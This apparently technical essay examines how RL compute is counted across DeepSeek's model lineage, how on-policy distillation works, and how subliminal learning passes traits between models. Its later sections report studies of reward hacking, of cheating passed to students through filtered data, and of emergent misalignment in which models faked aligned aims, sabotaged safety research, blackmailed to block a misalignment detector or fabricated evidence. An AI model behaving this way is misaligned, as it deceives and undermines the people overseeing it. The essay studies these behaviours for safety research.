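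DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples from the R1 project, without applying any RL to them. One was R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the starting model for RPT. DeepSeek's fine-tuning trained this model to reason like R1 but added nothing to its ratio of RL to pretraining compute.

### What V3.2's 10% covers

DeepSeek updated both models in 2025, releasing V3-0324 in March and R1-0528 in May, as *Assembly of Experts* (2025) records. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a later model, which started from a base checkpoint of V3.1 and received another 944 billion tokens of next-token training, mainly to adapt it to a form of attention that needs less compute.

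For post-training, DeepSeek first trained specialist models from the V3.2 base, each with large-scale RL in one domain, such as mathematics, programming or web search. The specialists then generated training data for the final model. Models trained on this data performed only slightly worse than the specialists, and a last stage called mixed RL, which covered reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences together, closed the gap.

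DeepSeek puts V3.2's post-training budget at more than 10% of its pretraining cost. That budget covers all post-training and may or may not include the specialists' RL, so the percentage isn't quite a ratio of RL to pretraining compute. It is also unclear which pretraining DeepSeek counts. If it counts only the 944 billion tokens of V3.2's continued pretraining, those would take about 170,000 GPU-hours at V3's rate of 180,000 per trillion tokens, and 10% of that is 17,000. If it counts V3's original pretraining, 10% is 266,000. The larger figure is more plausible, since R1 and R1-Zero together had already taken 147,000 GPU-hours and DeepSeek presents V3.2's RL as a large expansion. Still, the same published percentage could describe amounts of training that differ by a factor of sixteen.

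### Model-written text in the pretraining data

DeepSeek says it trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books and added no synthetic data. In the same passage, quoted by Stanford CRFM, it acknowledges that some of the pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models and that V3-Base may have learned from them.

This disclosure followed reports that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's outputs to train R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) reports that DeepSeek told the referees of its R1 paper that the model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek accepted that the base model would have taken in whatever AI-generated text was already online. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* likewise says that any such text was included in the training data unintentionally.

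None of these accounts gives the share of model-written text. OpenAI was already using RL on its chat models before V3's release, so some of those answers were probably RL-derived data. They count toward the denominator of the ratio for V3, R1 and every later model built on V3-Base, and even DeepSeek may not know how many there are.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives less information about where its training text came from. V4-Pro, the larger of two models, has 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active for each token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 33 trillion tokens from a corpus that extends V3's. DeepSeek filtered web data to remove "batched auto-generated and templated content", because training on too much of it can degrade a model. Such a filter would catch a site that publishes thousands of machine-made pages, but probably not a chatbot's answer pasted into a forum.

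During midtraining, DeepSeek also added agentic data, which shows models or people carrying out tasks with tools. DeepSeek doesn't say how much it added or who produced the data. Models write much of the agentic data that developers use, so V4's midtraining may contain many RL-derived tokens. DeepSeek claimed that V3-Base used no added synthetic data, but it makes no such claim in its description of V4's corpus.

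### Distillation on the student's own text

V4's post-training also starts with specialists. DeepSeek fine-tunes a model for each domain and then trains it with RL. It also trains separate specialists for different amounts of reasoning, because a model that should answer quickly needs a different reward from one that should think at length. DeepSeek then combines the specialists through on-policy distillation, using more than ten of them as teachers for one student. This step entirely replaces V3.2's mixed RL stage.

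In ordinary distillation, the student learns from text the teacher wrote. When the student later writes its own text, it makes mistakes the teacher wouldn't have made, and it has had no practice at continuing from them. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text, mistakes included, and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token.

The loss at one position is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's:

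D(pθ ‖ pT) = Σᵥ pθ(v) · log [pθ(v) / pT(v)]

Here v runs over every token in the vocabulary, and pθ(v) and pT(v) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to v after the text so far. The training algorithm adds up D over the positions in each of the student's outputs and lowers the average. "Reverse" means that the student's probabilities do the weighting, so the loss is high when the student often writes something that the teacher considers unlikely. V4 has several teachers, so its loss is a weighted sum:

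L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ · D(pθ ‖ pᵢ)

The weight wᵢ reflects the importance of teacher i. The student is meant to follow the mathematics specialist on mathematics and the coding specialist on code.

Suppose the student has just reached an answer to a problem and has three possible next words:

| Next word | Student | Teacher | log₂ (teacher / student) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Done" | 1/2 | 1/4 | −1 |
| "Wait" | 1/4 | 1/2 | +1 |
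| "So" | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

The divergence is ½ · 1 + ¼ · (−1) + ¼ · 0 = 0.25 bits. Lowering it makes the student more likely to write "Wait" and less likely to write "Done" until its probabilities match the teacher's, so on-policy distillation can be described as imitation.

The last column can also serve as a reward for each word. Its average over the student's own choices is −0.25, exactly the divergence with the sign reversed, so raising the average reward is the same as lowering the loss. The gradients agree too. With the earlier text held fixed, the direction that lowers D is the average of

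log [pT(v) / pθ(v)] · ∇ log pθ(v), with v drawn from pθ

This has the form of the RL gradient, A · ∇ log pθ, with the logarithm as the advantage A. Developers can therefore run on-policy distillation on ordinary RL software by using this logarithm as the advantage. *DeepSeek-V4* notes that earlier projects usually did this, scoring only the token that the student had written. DeepSeek instead compared the two models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary, because scoring only that token gives noisy gradients and often makes training unstable.

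The version that scores sampled tokens and the version that uses the whole vocabulary have the same gradient on average at a given position, but the first looks like RL and the second looks like imitation. A developer could switch between them to make training more stable, and someone counting RL compute might then add the entire stage to the total or remove it.

The reward also has an informative structure when the student and teacher come from the same base model. If p₀ is that base model, then

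log (pT / pθ) = log (pT / p₀) − log (pθ / p₀)

The term log (pT / p₀) is positive for tokens that the teacher's training made more likely. The other term penalises the student for moving away from the base model. *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) cites Yang and colleagues, who interpret the method as RL with a KL constraint, and these two terms are one way to see why. If RL made the teacher differ from the base model, on-policy distillation rewards the student for the same changes.

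V4's distillation lacks some features of ordinary RL. Its loss has no term for whether an answer is correct, so the student can score well with a wrong answer that the teacher would also have given. The reward disappears once the student matches the teacher, whereas RL on outcomes can keep reinforcing a shortcut that neither model used before. The worry that a model will discover new ways to earn reward applies mainly to the training of V4's specialists, though distillation could still pass on whatever they discovered.

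### What reaches the student

Experiments from 2026 show that on-policy distillation differs from both RL and ordinary fine-tuning, and that it passes on a teacher's abilities unevenly.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*, compared how the three methods change the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.1%. Fine-tuning left 8% of the weights unchanged, on-policy distillation 52% and RL 77%. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the fine-tuning run started from the base model and the other two from the fine-tuned model. But the result for distillation stayed between 49% and 57% with other teachers, students and data.

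Shen and colleagues argue against treating on-policy distillation as a midpoint between RL and fine-tuning, though these figures might suggest that it is partly RL. Their reason is that its updates quickly settle into a small set of directions and stay there. When the researchers restricted training to directions found early on, distillation worked as well as before, while fine-tuning got worse. Neither RL nor fine-tuning follows this pattern, so a fraction such as "half RL" wouldn't describe distillation.

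In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the substitution DeepSeek made in V4. They trained specialists with RL from Qwen3-8B and distilled them into a student that started from the same model. Students with one teacher reached 97% of the teacher's average score on two mathematics benchmarks close to the training data. On three sets of competition problems further from that data, these students scored 8.6 points below the starting model, and their teachers scored 11.4 points below it. Students with several teachers lost 11.2 points, while models trained with mixed RL on the same combinations of data lost 15.7.

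The benchmarks where models got worse were partly chosen for that reason. Wang and colleagues classed a benchmark as close to the training data only if every RL-trained teacher kept more than 97% of the starting model's score on it. At least one teacher therefore scored 97% or less of the starting model's score on each of the other benchmarks, which exaggerates the losses. A larger teacher, Qwen3-32B, provides a better check because it generally outperformed the student at the start, and its student still lost 3 points on those benchmarks. The losses disappeared when the teacher was strong and the training data covered a wider range of problems.

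A smaller experiment used artificial word problems like those of Zhang and colleagues. The student acquired 93% to 96% of the teacher's improvement on problems of the difficulty used in training, but only 76% to 86% on harder ones. These experiments measure skills, but if dispositions transfer in the same way, a student would resemble its teacher most closely in situations that the distillation data covers.

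How much a student learns from distillation depends on the teacher's training as well as its ability. Hong and colleagues gave students with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters two kinds of teacher: a model of the same size that had been through RL, and a larger model from the student's own family. The larger teachers had higher benchmark scores, but students learned little from them and improved substantially with the RL-trained teachers. The RL-trained teachers' largest disagreements with the student tended to come at the start of sentences and at decisions about how to proceed, while the larger teachers' came more often at technical details such as digits. In these cases, the student largely learned a way of managing its reasoning that the teacher had acquired through RL.

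On-policy distillation can also fail when the student is too weak. The student's text drifts into contexts where the teacher's feedback no longer helps, and the output becomes incoherent. Hong and colleagues found that first training the student on the teacher's own text can prevent this, even when that training barely improves accuracy by itself. A developer may therefore need ordinary imitation before on-policy distillation, which could itself count as either imitation or RL.

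### RL as a way to produce data

The DeepSeek lineage fits the view in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* that RL is "a kind of synthetic data generation". In this view, a developer uses compute to generate attempts and run a verifier that finds the good ones, then trains the model to predict those, much as it would predict text from the internet.

R1's history supports this view. DeepSeek ran a round of RL, kept the text it produced and discarded the weights. DeepSeek likewise trained V3.2's specialists to generate data for another model, and training on that data gave the other model nearly all of their performance. If RL is a way of producing text, its compute is part of what it takes to make the training data. Nobody counts the effort people put into writing the web as pretraining compute, so perhaps the ratio shouldn't count RL that only produced text.

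But RL also makes bad attempts less probable, and a collection of correct answers leaves those attempts out. *DeepSeek-V3.2* suggests that a model benefits most from learning from its own mistakes. The updates also change what the model attempts next. Early in training, R1-Zero almost never used the word "wait" to reconsider its work, and the word became much more frequent only after 8,000 steps. DeepSeek couldn't have collected the same text just by filtering V3-Base's first attempts. The data view therefore describes what a student receives from an RL-trained teacher better than it describes how the teacher learned to produce it.

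### A ledger for two generations

An invented example shows how these choices change the ratio. A developer makes two models of the same size and records the compute in arbitrary units:

| | Pretraining | RL | Writing traces for the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Model B | 100, including 8 on Model A's traces | 5 | 0 |

Model B starts from random weights, so only Model A's text connects the two. (Training on a token takes three times as many FLOPs as writing it, so 8 units would cover each trace between two and three times.) Model B's ratio has at least four possible values:

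| Method | Calculation | Ratio | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| By stage | 5 / 100 | 5% | How did the developer divide Model B's own training between its RL and pretraining stages? |
| By origin | (5 + 8) / (100 − 8) = 13 / 92 | 14% | How much of Model B's training used rewards or text from an RL-trained model, relative to other text? |
| With the ancestor's RL | (13 + 10 + 1) / 92 = 24 / 92 | 26% | How much RL, and use of its results, lies behind Model B, relative to the other text it read? |
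| Whole lineage | 24 / (92 + 100) = 24 / 192 | 12.5% | How did the developer divide the compute for both models? |

Model A's ratio is 10% when compute is counted by stage. Model B had half as much RL relative to pretraining as its predecessor by that method, but more when compute is counted by origin. Someone who believes that a higher ratio makes a model less like the human text it was trained on could therefore rank the two models either way, depending on the method.

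The methods diverge further with each generation. Suppose every later model repeats Model B's training and also spends 1 unit on writing traces for its successor. The ratio stays at 5% when counted by stage and 14% when counted by origin. If the numerator includes all the ancestors' RL, it grows by 14 units per generation (5 for RL, 8 for training on traces and 1 for writing them). The ratio then passes 100% in the seventh generation, although the training recipe hasn't changed since the second. If the denominator also covers the whole lineage, it grows by 92 units per generation, and the ratio settles at about 15%.

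### Why a convention isn't enough

The developer or the field could fix a convention for the ratio, as the European Commission did for total training compute. That would be enough to compare models that share a recipe. For example, Olmo 3.1 Think has a higher ratio than Olmo 3 Think whether its traces count as pretraining or RL, because Ai2 only extended the same RL run.

For models with different recipes, each convention loses something that could matter for dispositions.

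Counting by stage leaves out all the RL done on a model's teachers. Suppose a model is trained like V4, with invented compute figures of 100 for pretraining, 10 for the specialists' RL and 2 for on-policy distillation. If the student starts from weights that have had no RL, its ratio is 0% when distillation counts as imitation, 2% when it counts as RL, and 12% when the specialists' RL is also included. A developer could report a much lower ratio by stage if it moved RL from the final model to its teachers, but there would be no reason to think that reward had influenced the final model any less.

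Counting by origin measures how much text the student is trained on, which may have little to do with how much it learns from that text. R1-Zero's few thousand rewritten attempts would barely change the count. The method also needs a count of model-written text, which DeepSeek hasn't published for V3-Base and may not have.

Adding the ancestor's RL overcorrects. If Model B used 0.01 units of compute on Model A's traces instead of 8, its ratio would still be 16%, because all of Model A's RL would still count. Dividing that RL and the compute used to write the traces among ten models that used them would lower Model B's original 26% to 15%. But then Model B's ratio would fall whenever another company trained on the same traces, even though Model B hadn't changed. Applying the method to V3-Base would also require knowing the RL compute of unidentified OpenAI models.

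Counting compute across the whole lineage treats Model A's pretraining as if it reduced the share of RL in Model B's training, though Model B was never trained on most of that text. The method makes more sense for V3.2, which started from the weights of a V3.1 checkpoint. Using it in both cases counts a small set of borrowed traces the same way as inherited weights.

As with Olmo 3's traces, the best convention for studying dispositions depends on whether a teacher model's text passes on the teacher's traits as well as its skills, so choosing a convention now means assuming an answer.

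## Subliminal learning: traits passed on through imitation

If a teacher model cheats in the text it writes, a student model trained to imitate that text may learn to cheat too. A developer can try to prevent this by deleting the examples of cheating, but that may not be enough. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported in 2025 that students can acquire a teacher's trait even from text that shows no visible sign of it, and called this subliminal learning. *Nature* published their paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in 2026.

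### Number sequences from a biased teacher

The experiment has five steps, as described by van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*:

1. The researchers give a teacher a trait, either by fine-tuning it or through a system prompt (standing instructions that precede a conversation). One prompt tells the model that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time.
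2. The teacher writes something unrelated, such as number sequences, code or reasoning traces.
3. A filter removes anything that refers to the trait, openly or subtly.
4. The researchers fine-tune a student on what remains. The student starts from the same model as the teacher.
5. They ask the student neutral questions, such as what its favourite animal is.

A control student gets the same training on text from a model without the trait. If only the first student shows the trait, fine-tuning on numbers in general can't be the reason.

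Cloud and colleagues worked mainly with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which outsiders can no longer fine-tune, so van der Weijden and colleagues repeated the animal experiment on open-weight models. For each of ten animals, a teacher extended 30,000 number sequences by up to ten numbers each, and the students trained on 10,000 of these continuations. The results for Qwen2.5-7B broadly matched the original. The effect was larger for politicians. A Qwen student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, versus 0.06% for the control. Yet a simple classifier could hardly tell biased number sequences from control ones, scoring 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

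Transfer was uneven. Qwen students trained on numbers from teachers that favored elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. The effect was smaller in Gemma3-4B and almost absent in Ministral-8B. Training also damaged Qwen's answers. When the teacher favored an animal, about half of the student's answers did not cleanly name one animal, compared with about 1% for the control.

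Cloud and colleagues ran the same experiment with misaligned teachers, and the students inherited the misalignment from numbers, code and reasoning traces. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to give harmful answers in one kind of task, such as medical advice, and then used them to train students on benign prompts. An answer counted as misaligned if a judge model gave it less than 30 out of 100 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, more than 50 for coherence.

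Students became misaligned both when they were fine-tuned on the teacher's text and under on-policy distillation, which trains students on text they generate themselves. On-policy distillation passed on more misalignment. Changing the training data, for example to mathematics problems, changed how much misalignment the student inherited, but the teacher determined on which tasks the misalignment was strongest. An aligned teacher could also realign a misaligned student.

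Some traits can't appear in the training data. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), one teacher model grew peppier as a conversation went on. Its students learned from single exchanges, which can't show that escalation, but they described it in detail when questioned. These descriptions are self-reports, and the students may behave differently in a long conversation.

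### Why imitation can move a student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the mechanism in a small network that recognises handwritten digits, a setup also described in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026). This network, the teacher, has extra, untrained outputs that play no part in the task. Learning to recognise digits still changes these outputs because they depend on the same inner layers. A student with the same starting weights then learns to match the teacher's extra outputs using only random noise as input, and gains some ability to recognise digits without having seen any.

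Their theorem explains this for a single gradient step. Let θ₀ be the weights that both models start from, and let the teacher's training change them by a small amount δ. Let M be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs on the imitation data with respect to the weights, calculated at θ₀. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Mδ. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by

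Δ = η MᵀM δ

and therefore

Δ · δ = η ‖Mδ‖² ≥ 0

So the student moves partly in the teacher's direction, unless training left the teacher's outputs on this data unchanged, in which case the student doesn't move. The next-token loss puts another matrix between Mᵀ and M, but the result still can't be negative.

A model with two weights, a and b, shows how this works. Suppose its trait output is a + b, its number output is a + 2b, and the teacher and student both start with both weights at 0. Training the teacher on the trait raises each of its weights by 0.1, which raises its number output to 0.3. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, one step towards matching that number changes the student's weights by 0.1 · 0.3 · (1, 2) = (0.03, 0.06). The student's trait output rises to 0.09, though it trained only on the number output.

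Nothing here depends on how the teacher acquired δ. If the teacher took one small RL step, then δ = ε∇J, where J is the expected reward and ε the step size. The student's expected reward changes by about

∇J · Δ = (η/ε) ‖Mδ‖² ≥ 0

Imitating the teacher on unrelated text therefore raises the student's expected reward on a task it has never attempted, if the RL step changed the teacher's outputs on that text. If we classify training steps by their loss, the student's step counts entirely as imitation.

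The theorem assumes that the student starts from θ₀ and takes one small step, whereas real distillation takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the theorem doesn't guarantee that later steps still favour the trait, though its experiment with the digit network suggests that they can. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) argues that a larger change in the teacher gives the student a clearer signal at first but can reduce the share of the change that distillation recovers. Distillation may therefore pass on a smaller fraction of the changes that a long RL run makes to the teacher. The theorem also doesn't show whether the effect is large enough to notice.

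### When the base models differ

The shared starting point matters because the same weights can have different effects in different models. If the student's trait output in the two-weight example were a − b, the same step would lower it by 0.03.

Cloud and colleagues found that transfer largely failed between different base models, for example when a Qwen student was trained on numbers generated by GPT-4.1. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found the same for the skill of counting letters. They trained a Qwen teacher to count letters, had it answer unrelated questions, and trained students on the answers. In the best setup, this raised the letter-counting score of a student with the same base model from 27.3% to 59.8%. A student based on NVIDIA's Nemotron scored 9.5%, close to its control's 9.3%. Nemotron could learn the skill, since direct training raised its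 score to 80.9%.

One explanation, from *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), is that a trait corresponds to a direction in a model's internal activity, and parts of that direction are specific to that model. Those parts affect the numbers the model writes, and a student can reproduce those parts only if its internal activity has a similar layout. In the paper's experiments, preferences that researchers couldn't induce by adding a direction like this, including those for raccoons and frogs, didn't transfer either.

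Later work suggests that transfer is usually weaker when the student and teacher have different base models, but that it can still occur. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), two students learned from the same million number sequences, written by a Qwen model that had been told to love cats. The Qwen student then named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student named cats in a few per cent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 before training.

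Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, separated the things that two models can share. They fine-tuned small open models on number sequences and measured the probability that each gave to its teacher's favourite animal:

| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
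| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Sharing a base model mattered much less under on-policy distillation. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of the 30, the teacher from another model passed on more of the preference than a teacher made from the student's own base model did. But this method can show the student the teacher's probability for the word "bear" at every position. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, transfer fell sharply when Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the loss, and it almost disappeared when a smaller Pythia model taught a larger one.

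Transfer should therefore be easiest between models in one developer's lineage, such as R1-Zero and R1, which DeepSeek made from V3-Base. The models that wrote Olmo 3's reasoning traces had different base models from Olmo 3's, so hidden signals are less likely to transfer. But those traces are in ordinary language, and *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work in which traits passed between model families more easily through language than through numbers.

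### Teachers that cheat

A preference for owls is very different from a disposition that comes from pursuing reward. The closest published test is another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, in which a model plays chess against an engine and can win only by tampering with the game, for example by overwriting the board position.

The teacher was Qwen3.6-27B with a fixed vector added to its internal activity. An evolutionary search chose the vector that earned the most reward, which was given for winning and for more severe cheating. The teacher won 90.6% of its games. It then continued number sequences, and a filter kept 100,000 answers that contained only numbers and separators. Students from the same base model learned to match the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position.

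The three students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games and won 43.2%. Each played 64 games, and they tried to cheat in 50%, 62.5% and 62.5% of them. The untrained model tried in 10.9%. Students of the unmodified model, or of models with random vectors added, tried in at most 7.3%, so training on numbers alone doesn't explain the result.

This is good evidence that imitation can pass on a habit selected by reward, but the setup differs from a commercial pipeline. The search rewarded cheating directly and adjusted one vector, whereas RL usually rewards cheating by accident and adjusts the weights. The students also learned from probabilities, which contain much more information than the text alone. Dubiński and colleagues tried training on probabilities and on text alone with a different habit, answering in French whenever a prompt mentioned a woman's name. Students that matched probabilities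 on 90,000 number sequences did this 23.5% of the time. Ordinary next-token training on the text alone also passed on the habit, but it took 4.5 million sequences, fifty times as many, and the rate peaked at 17.0% and ended at 8.5%.

Developers more often screen reasoning traces by their final answers, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero's attempts. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* tested a similar screen on programming problems that each included one incorrect test. A solution could pass every test only by treating the incorrect one as a special case. The researchers told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, which it did 28% of the time. They generated up to ten attempts per problem, kept only honest solutions and checked them by hand, which left 146 examples.

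They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples without the instruction to cheat. Although the final answers in the examples were honest, the model cheated significantly more often on new problems of the same kind than it had before training. When they left the instruction in the training prompts, cheating fell.

The signal was partly visible in this case. Half the traces mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noticed that one was wrong. The same examples made GPT-4o cheat more. GPT-4.1 started with a high rate of cheating, and the examples lowered it, but by less than training with the instruction left in. Since the effect reached other models, the researchers concluded that it wasn't purely subliminal. Their teacher had been instructed to cheat and hadn't learned to do it from reward. Askin and colleagues cite a study of production training in which the teacher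 did learn to cheat through RL, and removing the cheating episodes from the data didn't remove the misalignment that followed.

Screening a model's recorded actions can even give the wrong prediction about what a student trained on them will learn. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) filtered records of a biased teacher using tools. The remaining actions were more cautious than the original model's, so copying them should have made a student safer, but the unsafe tendency still transferred. The filtered text did differ in style, though. The teacher's plans averaged 9 to 14 words, compared with about 65 for the original model, and a classifier that only counted words could tell them apart perfectly.

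### From fine-tuning to trillions of tokens

A student can therefore acquire a disposition that reward produced in its teacher without any RL of its own. Reward may have had a large influence on a model with a low ratio of RL to pretraining compute, through text that counts as pretraining, but the ratio doesn't show whether it did.

Nobody seems to have measured how large the effect is when RL-derived data makes up a few per cent of trillions of pretraining tokens. Measuring this would require pretraining two models on otherwise identical corpora, one with traces from a teacher that learned to cheat through RL and the other with traces from the same teacher before that training. The studies above fine-tuned finished models or saved checkpoints, mostly on data from a single teacher.

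*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) provides the closest evidence on small shares of biased data. It replaced part of a set of 10,000 biased number sequences with unbiased ones, and the student's preference for the teacher's favorite animal grew with the share of biased data. A very small share can matter when the traces contain visible cheating. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), about 1.2% of some 15,600 traces written by o4-mini contained cheating. These fewer than 200 traces strongly affected how much models cheated in later RL. o4-mini also wrote some of the traces in Olmo 3's midtraining.

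It isn't clear whether the share of teacher-generated text in the training data or its absolute amount matters more. Ten thousand continuations of ten numbers come to perhaps half a million tokens. Olmo 3's midtraining mixture had more than 10,000 times as many tokens of traces, but even counting repeats, traces were only about 0.4% of everything its 32B base model was trained on. Several teachers generated the traces, which would further dilute the quirks of any one teacher but not a tendency that RL had given all of them.

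The effect of the traces may also depend on when the student reads them. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in pretraining and found that number sequences transferred preferences only weakly to early checkpoints, with a sharp rise in later ones. Under on-policy distillation, a checkpoint from step 2,000 of 143,000 learned almost nothing from teachers taken from later checkpoints, while checkpoints from step 4,000 onwards did learn. If the same holds for text mixed into pretraining, traces in midtraining would have more influence than the same traces at the start.

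Researchers also disagree about whether the effect can occur in pretraining. Most of these experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to that method. If that were right, the results would be weak evidence about pretraining and midtraining, which normally update every weight. But Tang and colleagues also found transfer when they updated all the weights of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, so LoRA isn't necessary, at least in a model that small.

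## Experiments that changed dispositions while compute shares barely moved

Even if everyone agreed on how to calculate a model's compute ratio, using it to judge the model's dispositions would still mean assuming that a training stage with a larger share of the compute has more influence on them. Several experiments bear on this assumption because they changed what a stage taught while keeping its compute almost the same.

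### Cheating that spreads beyond the task

In the best-known of these experiments, which Anthropic published in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues applied RL to models in coding environments where a program could pass the tests without solving the problem. Passing the tests this way is a form of reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the developer didn't intend. In part of the study, they first trained a model on synthetic documents about reward hacking, written to resemble ordinary pretraining text. The models learned to cheat during RL and also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to the coding tasks, which researchers call emergent misalignment. They pretended to share their developers' aims, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals.

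The most reliable remedy, inoculation prompting, was to tell the model in the RL system prompt that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer led to broader misbehaviour. The method adds only a little text to each prompt, so it hardly affects the compute ratio.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both results with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained it with RL on 103 programming problems, after making the test cases incorrect and adding hints to the prompt about ways to get past them. They then tested the model for misalignment in other situations. One test lets the model use blackmail to stop the launch of a system that would detect misaligned models. Another lets it fabricate evidence against a human colleague to expand its own role. In the rest, an automated auditor draws the model into difficult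 situations, and a judge rates the conversations on eight scales, such as deceiving the user unprompted. The overall score is the average of the first two test results and the eight ratings, and a higher score is worse.

Models that learned to cheat under the plain prompt scored between 0.25 and 0.36 across runs. In other runs, the prompt also included statements that the only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. Those models also learned to cheat, but they scored about the same as models that had not learned to.

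The RL run had 24 steps of four problems each. Even if the model had made 64 attempts at every problem and written 10,000 tokens each time, it would have produced about 61 million tokens. By the earlier rules of thumb for FLOPs, the run would have used as much compute as pretraining on 82 million tokens, which is less than 0.01% of the compute for pretraining on a trillion tokens. This amount of RL is too small to show up in a rounded ratio, but it made the model broadly misaligned, and changing the instructions prevented the misalignment.

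Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model the same message before RL began. They generated about 56,000 documents (200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix weaknesses, then trained the model on a mix of these documents and an equal amount of ordinary text. The model seemed to believe the documents. It described reward hacking favourably, maintained that view when challenged, and rated its own cheating more highly than the original model did.

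After RL, however, these models scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than every model that had learned to cheat without reading the documents. A couple of sentences in the prompt had therefore worked better than 200 million tokens of documents. Some of the misalignment was present before RL, since the documents alone made the model more willing to interfere with the monitoring system, but these models still scored worse when Jose and Stastny left that test out. They suggest that the documents strengthened an association between cheating and misbehaviour that the model had presumably learned in pretraining.

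This replication covers one model and one set of tasks. In another replication, Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the open models they tested. They agreed with a reader that this result was hard to interpret because their rates of misalignment were low and their error bars fairly wide.

Inoculation also doesn't remove the trait completely. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested models that had been fine-tuned on insecure code with a training prompt describing the assistant as malicious and evil. The models behaved well with an ordinary system prompt, but became misaligned when told they were evil, and to some degree when told only that they wrote insecure code. The training prompt seems to have changed when the trait appears, which is still a large change in the model's default behavior.

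### Replacing a twentieth of the reinforcement-learning data

Inoculation prompting can change the rollouts as well as their meaning, for example by making a model start cheating sooner. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They ran RL twice from the same starting point, with the same amount of compute. One run used OpenAI's standard mixture of tasks, and the other replaced 5% of that mixture with synthetic conversations that rewarded fifteen traits, including honesty, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm.

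A language model wrote the conversations, which cover twelve fields such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation comes with criteria for a good answer. For instance, a health conversation might test truthfulness by including an unsupported medical claim for the model to correct.

The second model did better on 44 of 53 alignment evaluations that others had built independently of this dataset. The average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and the second model did significantly worse on three evaluations. Both models have the same compute ratio when compute is counted by stage.

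The effect wasn't limited to the subjects in the new data. In another version, the replacement conversations were all about health. That model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations, by an average of 11.3 points across the 19. These included evaluations unrelated to health:

| Evaluation (higher is better) | Standard RL | With 5% health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding reward hacks on impossible coding tasks | 13.6% | 40.0% |
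| Avoiding deception in its reasoning | 59.5% | 66.3% |
| Questions about its goals and behaviour | 94.0% | 98.3% |
| General misalignment | 84.0% | 87.7% |

The last difference could easily be due to chance, but the other three are statistically significant. In the reverse experiment, a model whose replacement conversations excluded health and science still improved on health evaluations.

The significance tests need some caution because they account for variation between samples of a model's answers, but not for chance differences between models trained on identical data. OpenAI also built some of the evaluations itself. Even so, improvement on most of 53 varied evaluations would be surprising if 5% of the data could have only 5% of the influence.

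Anthropic reports similar sensitivity to the content of safety training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes efforts to stop Claude models from blackmailing or sabotaging people in fictional dilemmas. The researchers added tool definitions to RL environments that had previously contained only conversation, and varied the system prompts more. Misaligned behaviour fell substantially, even though the user's requests stayed the same and the tools did not help with them.

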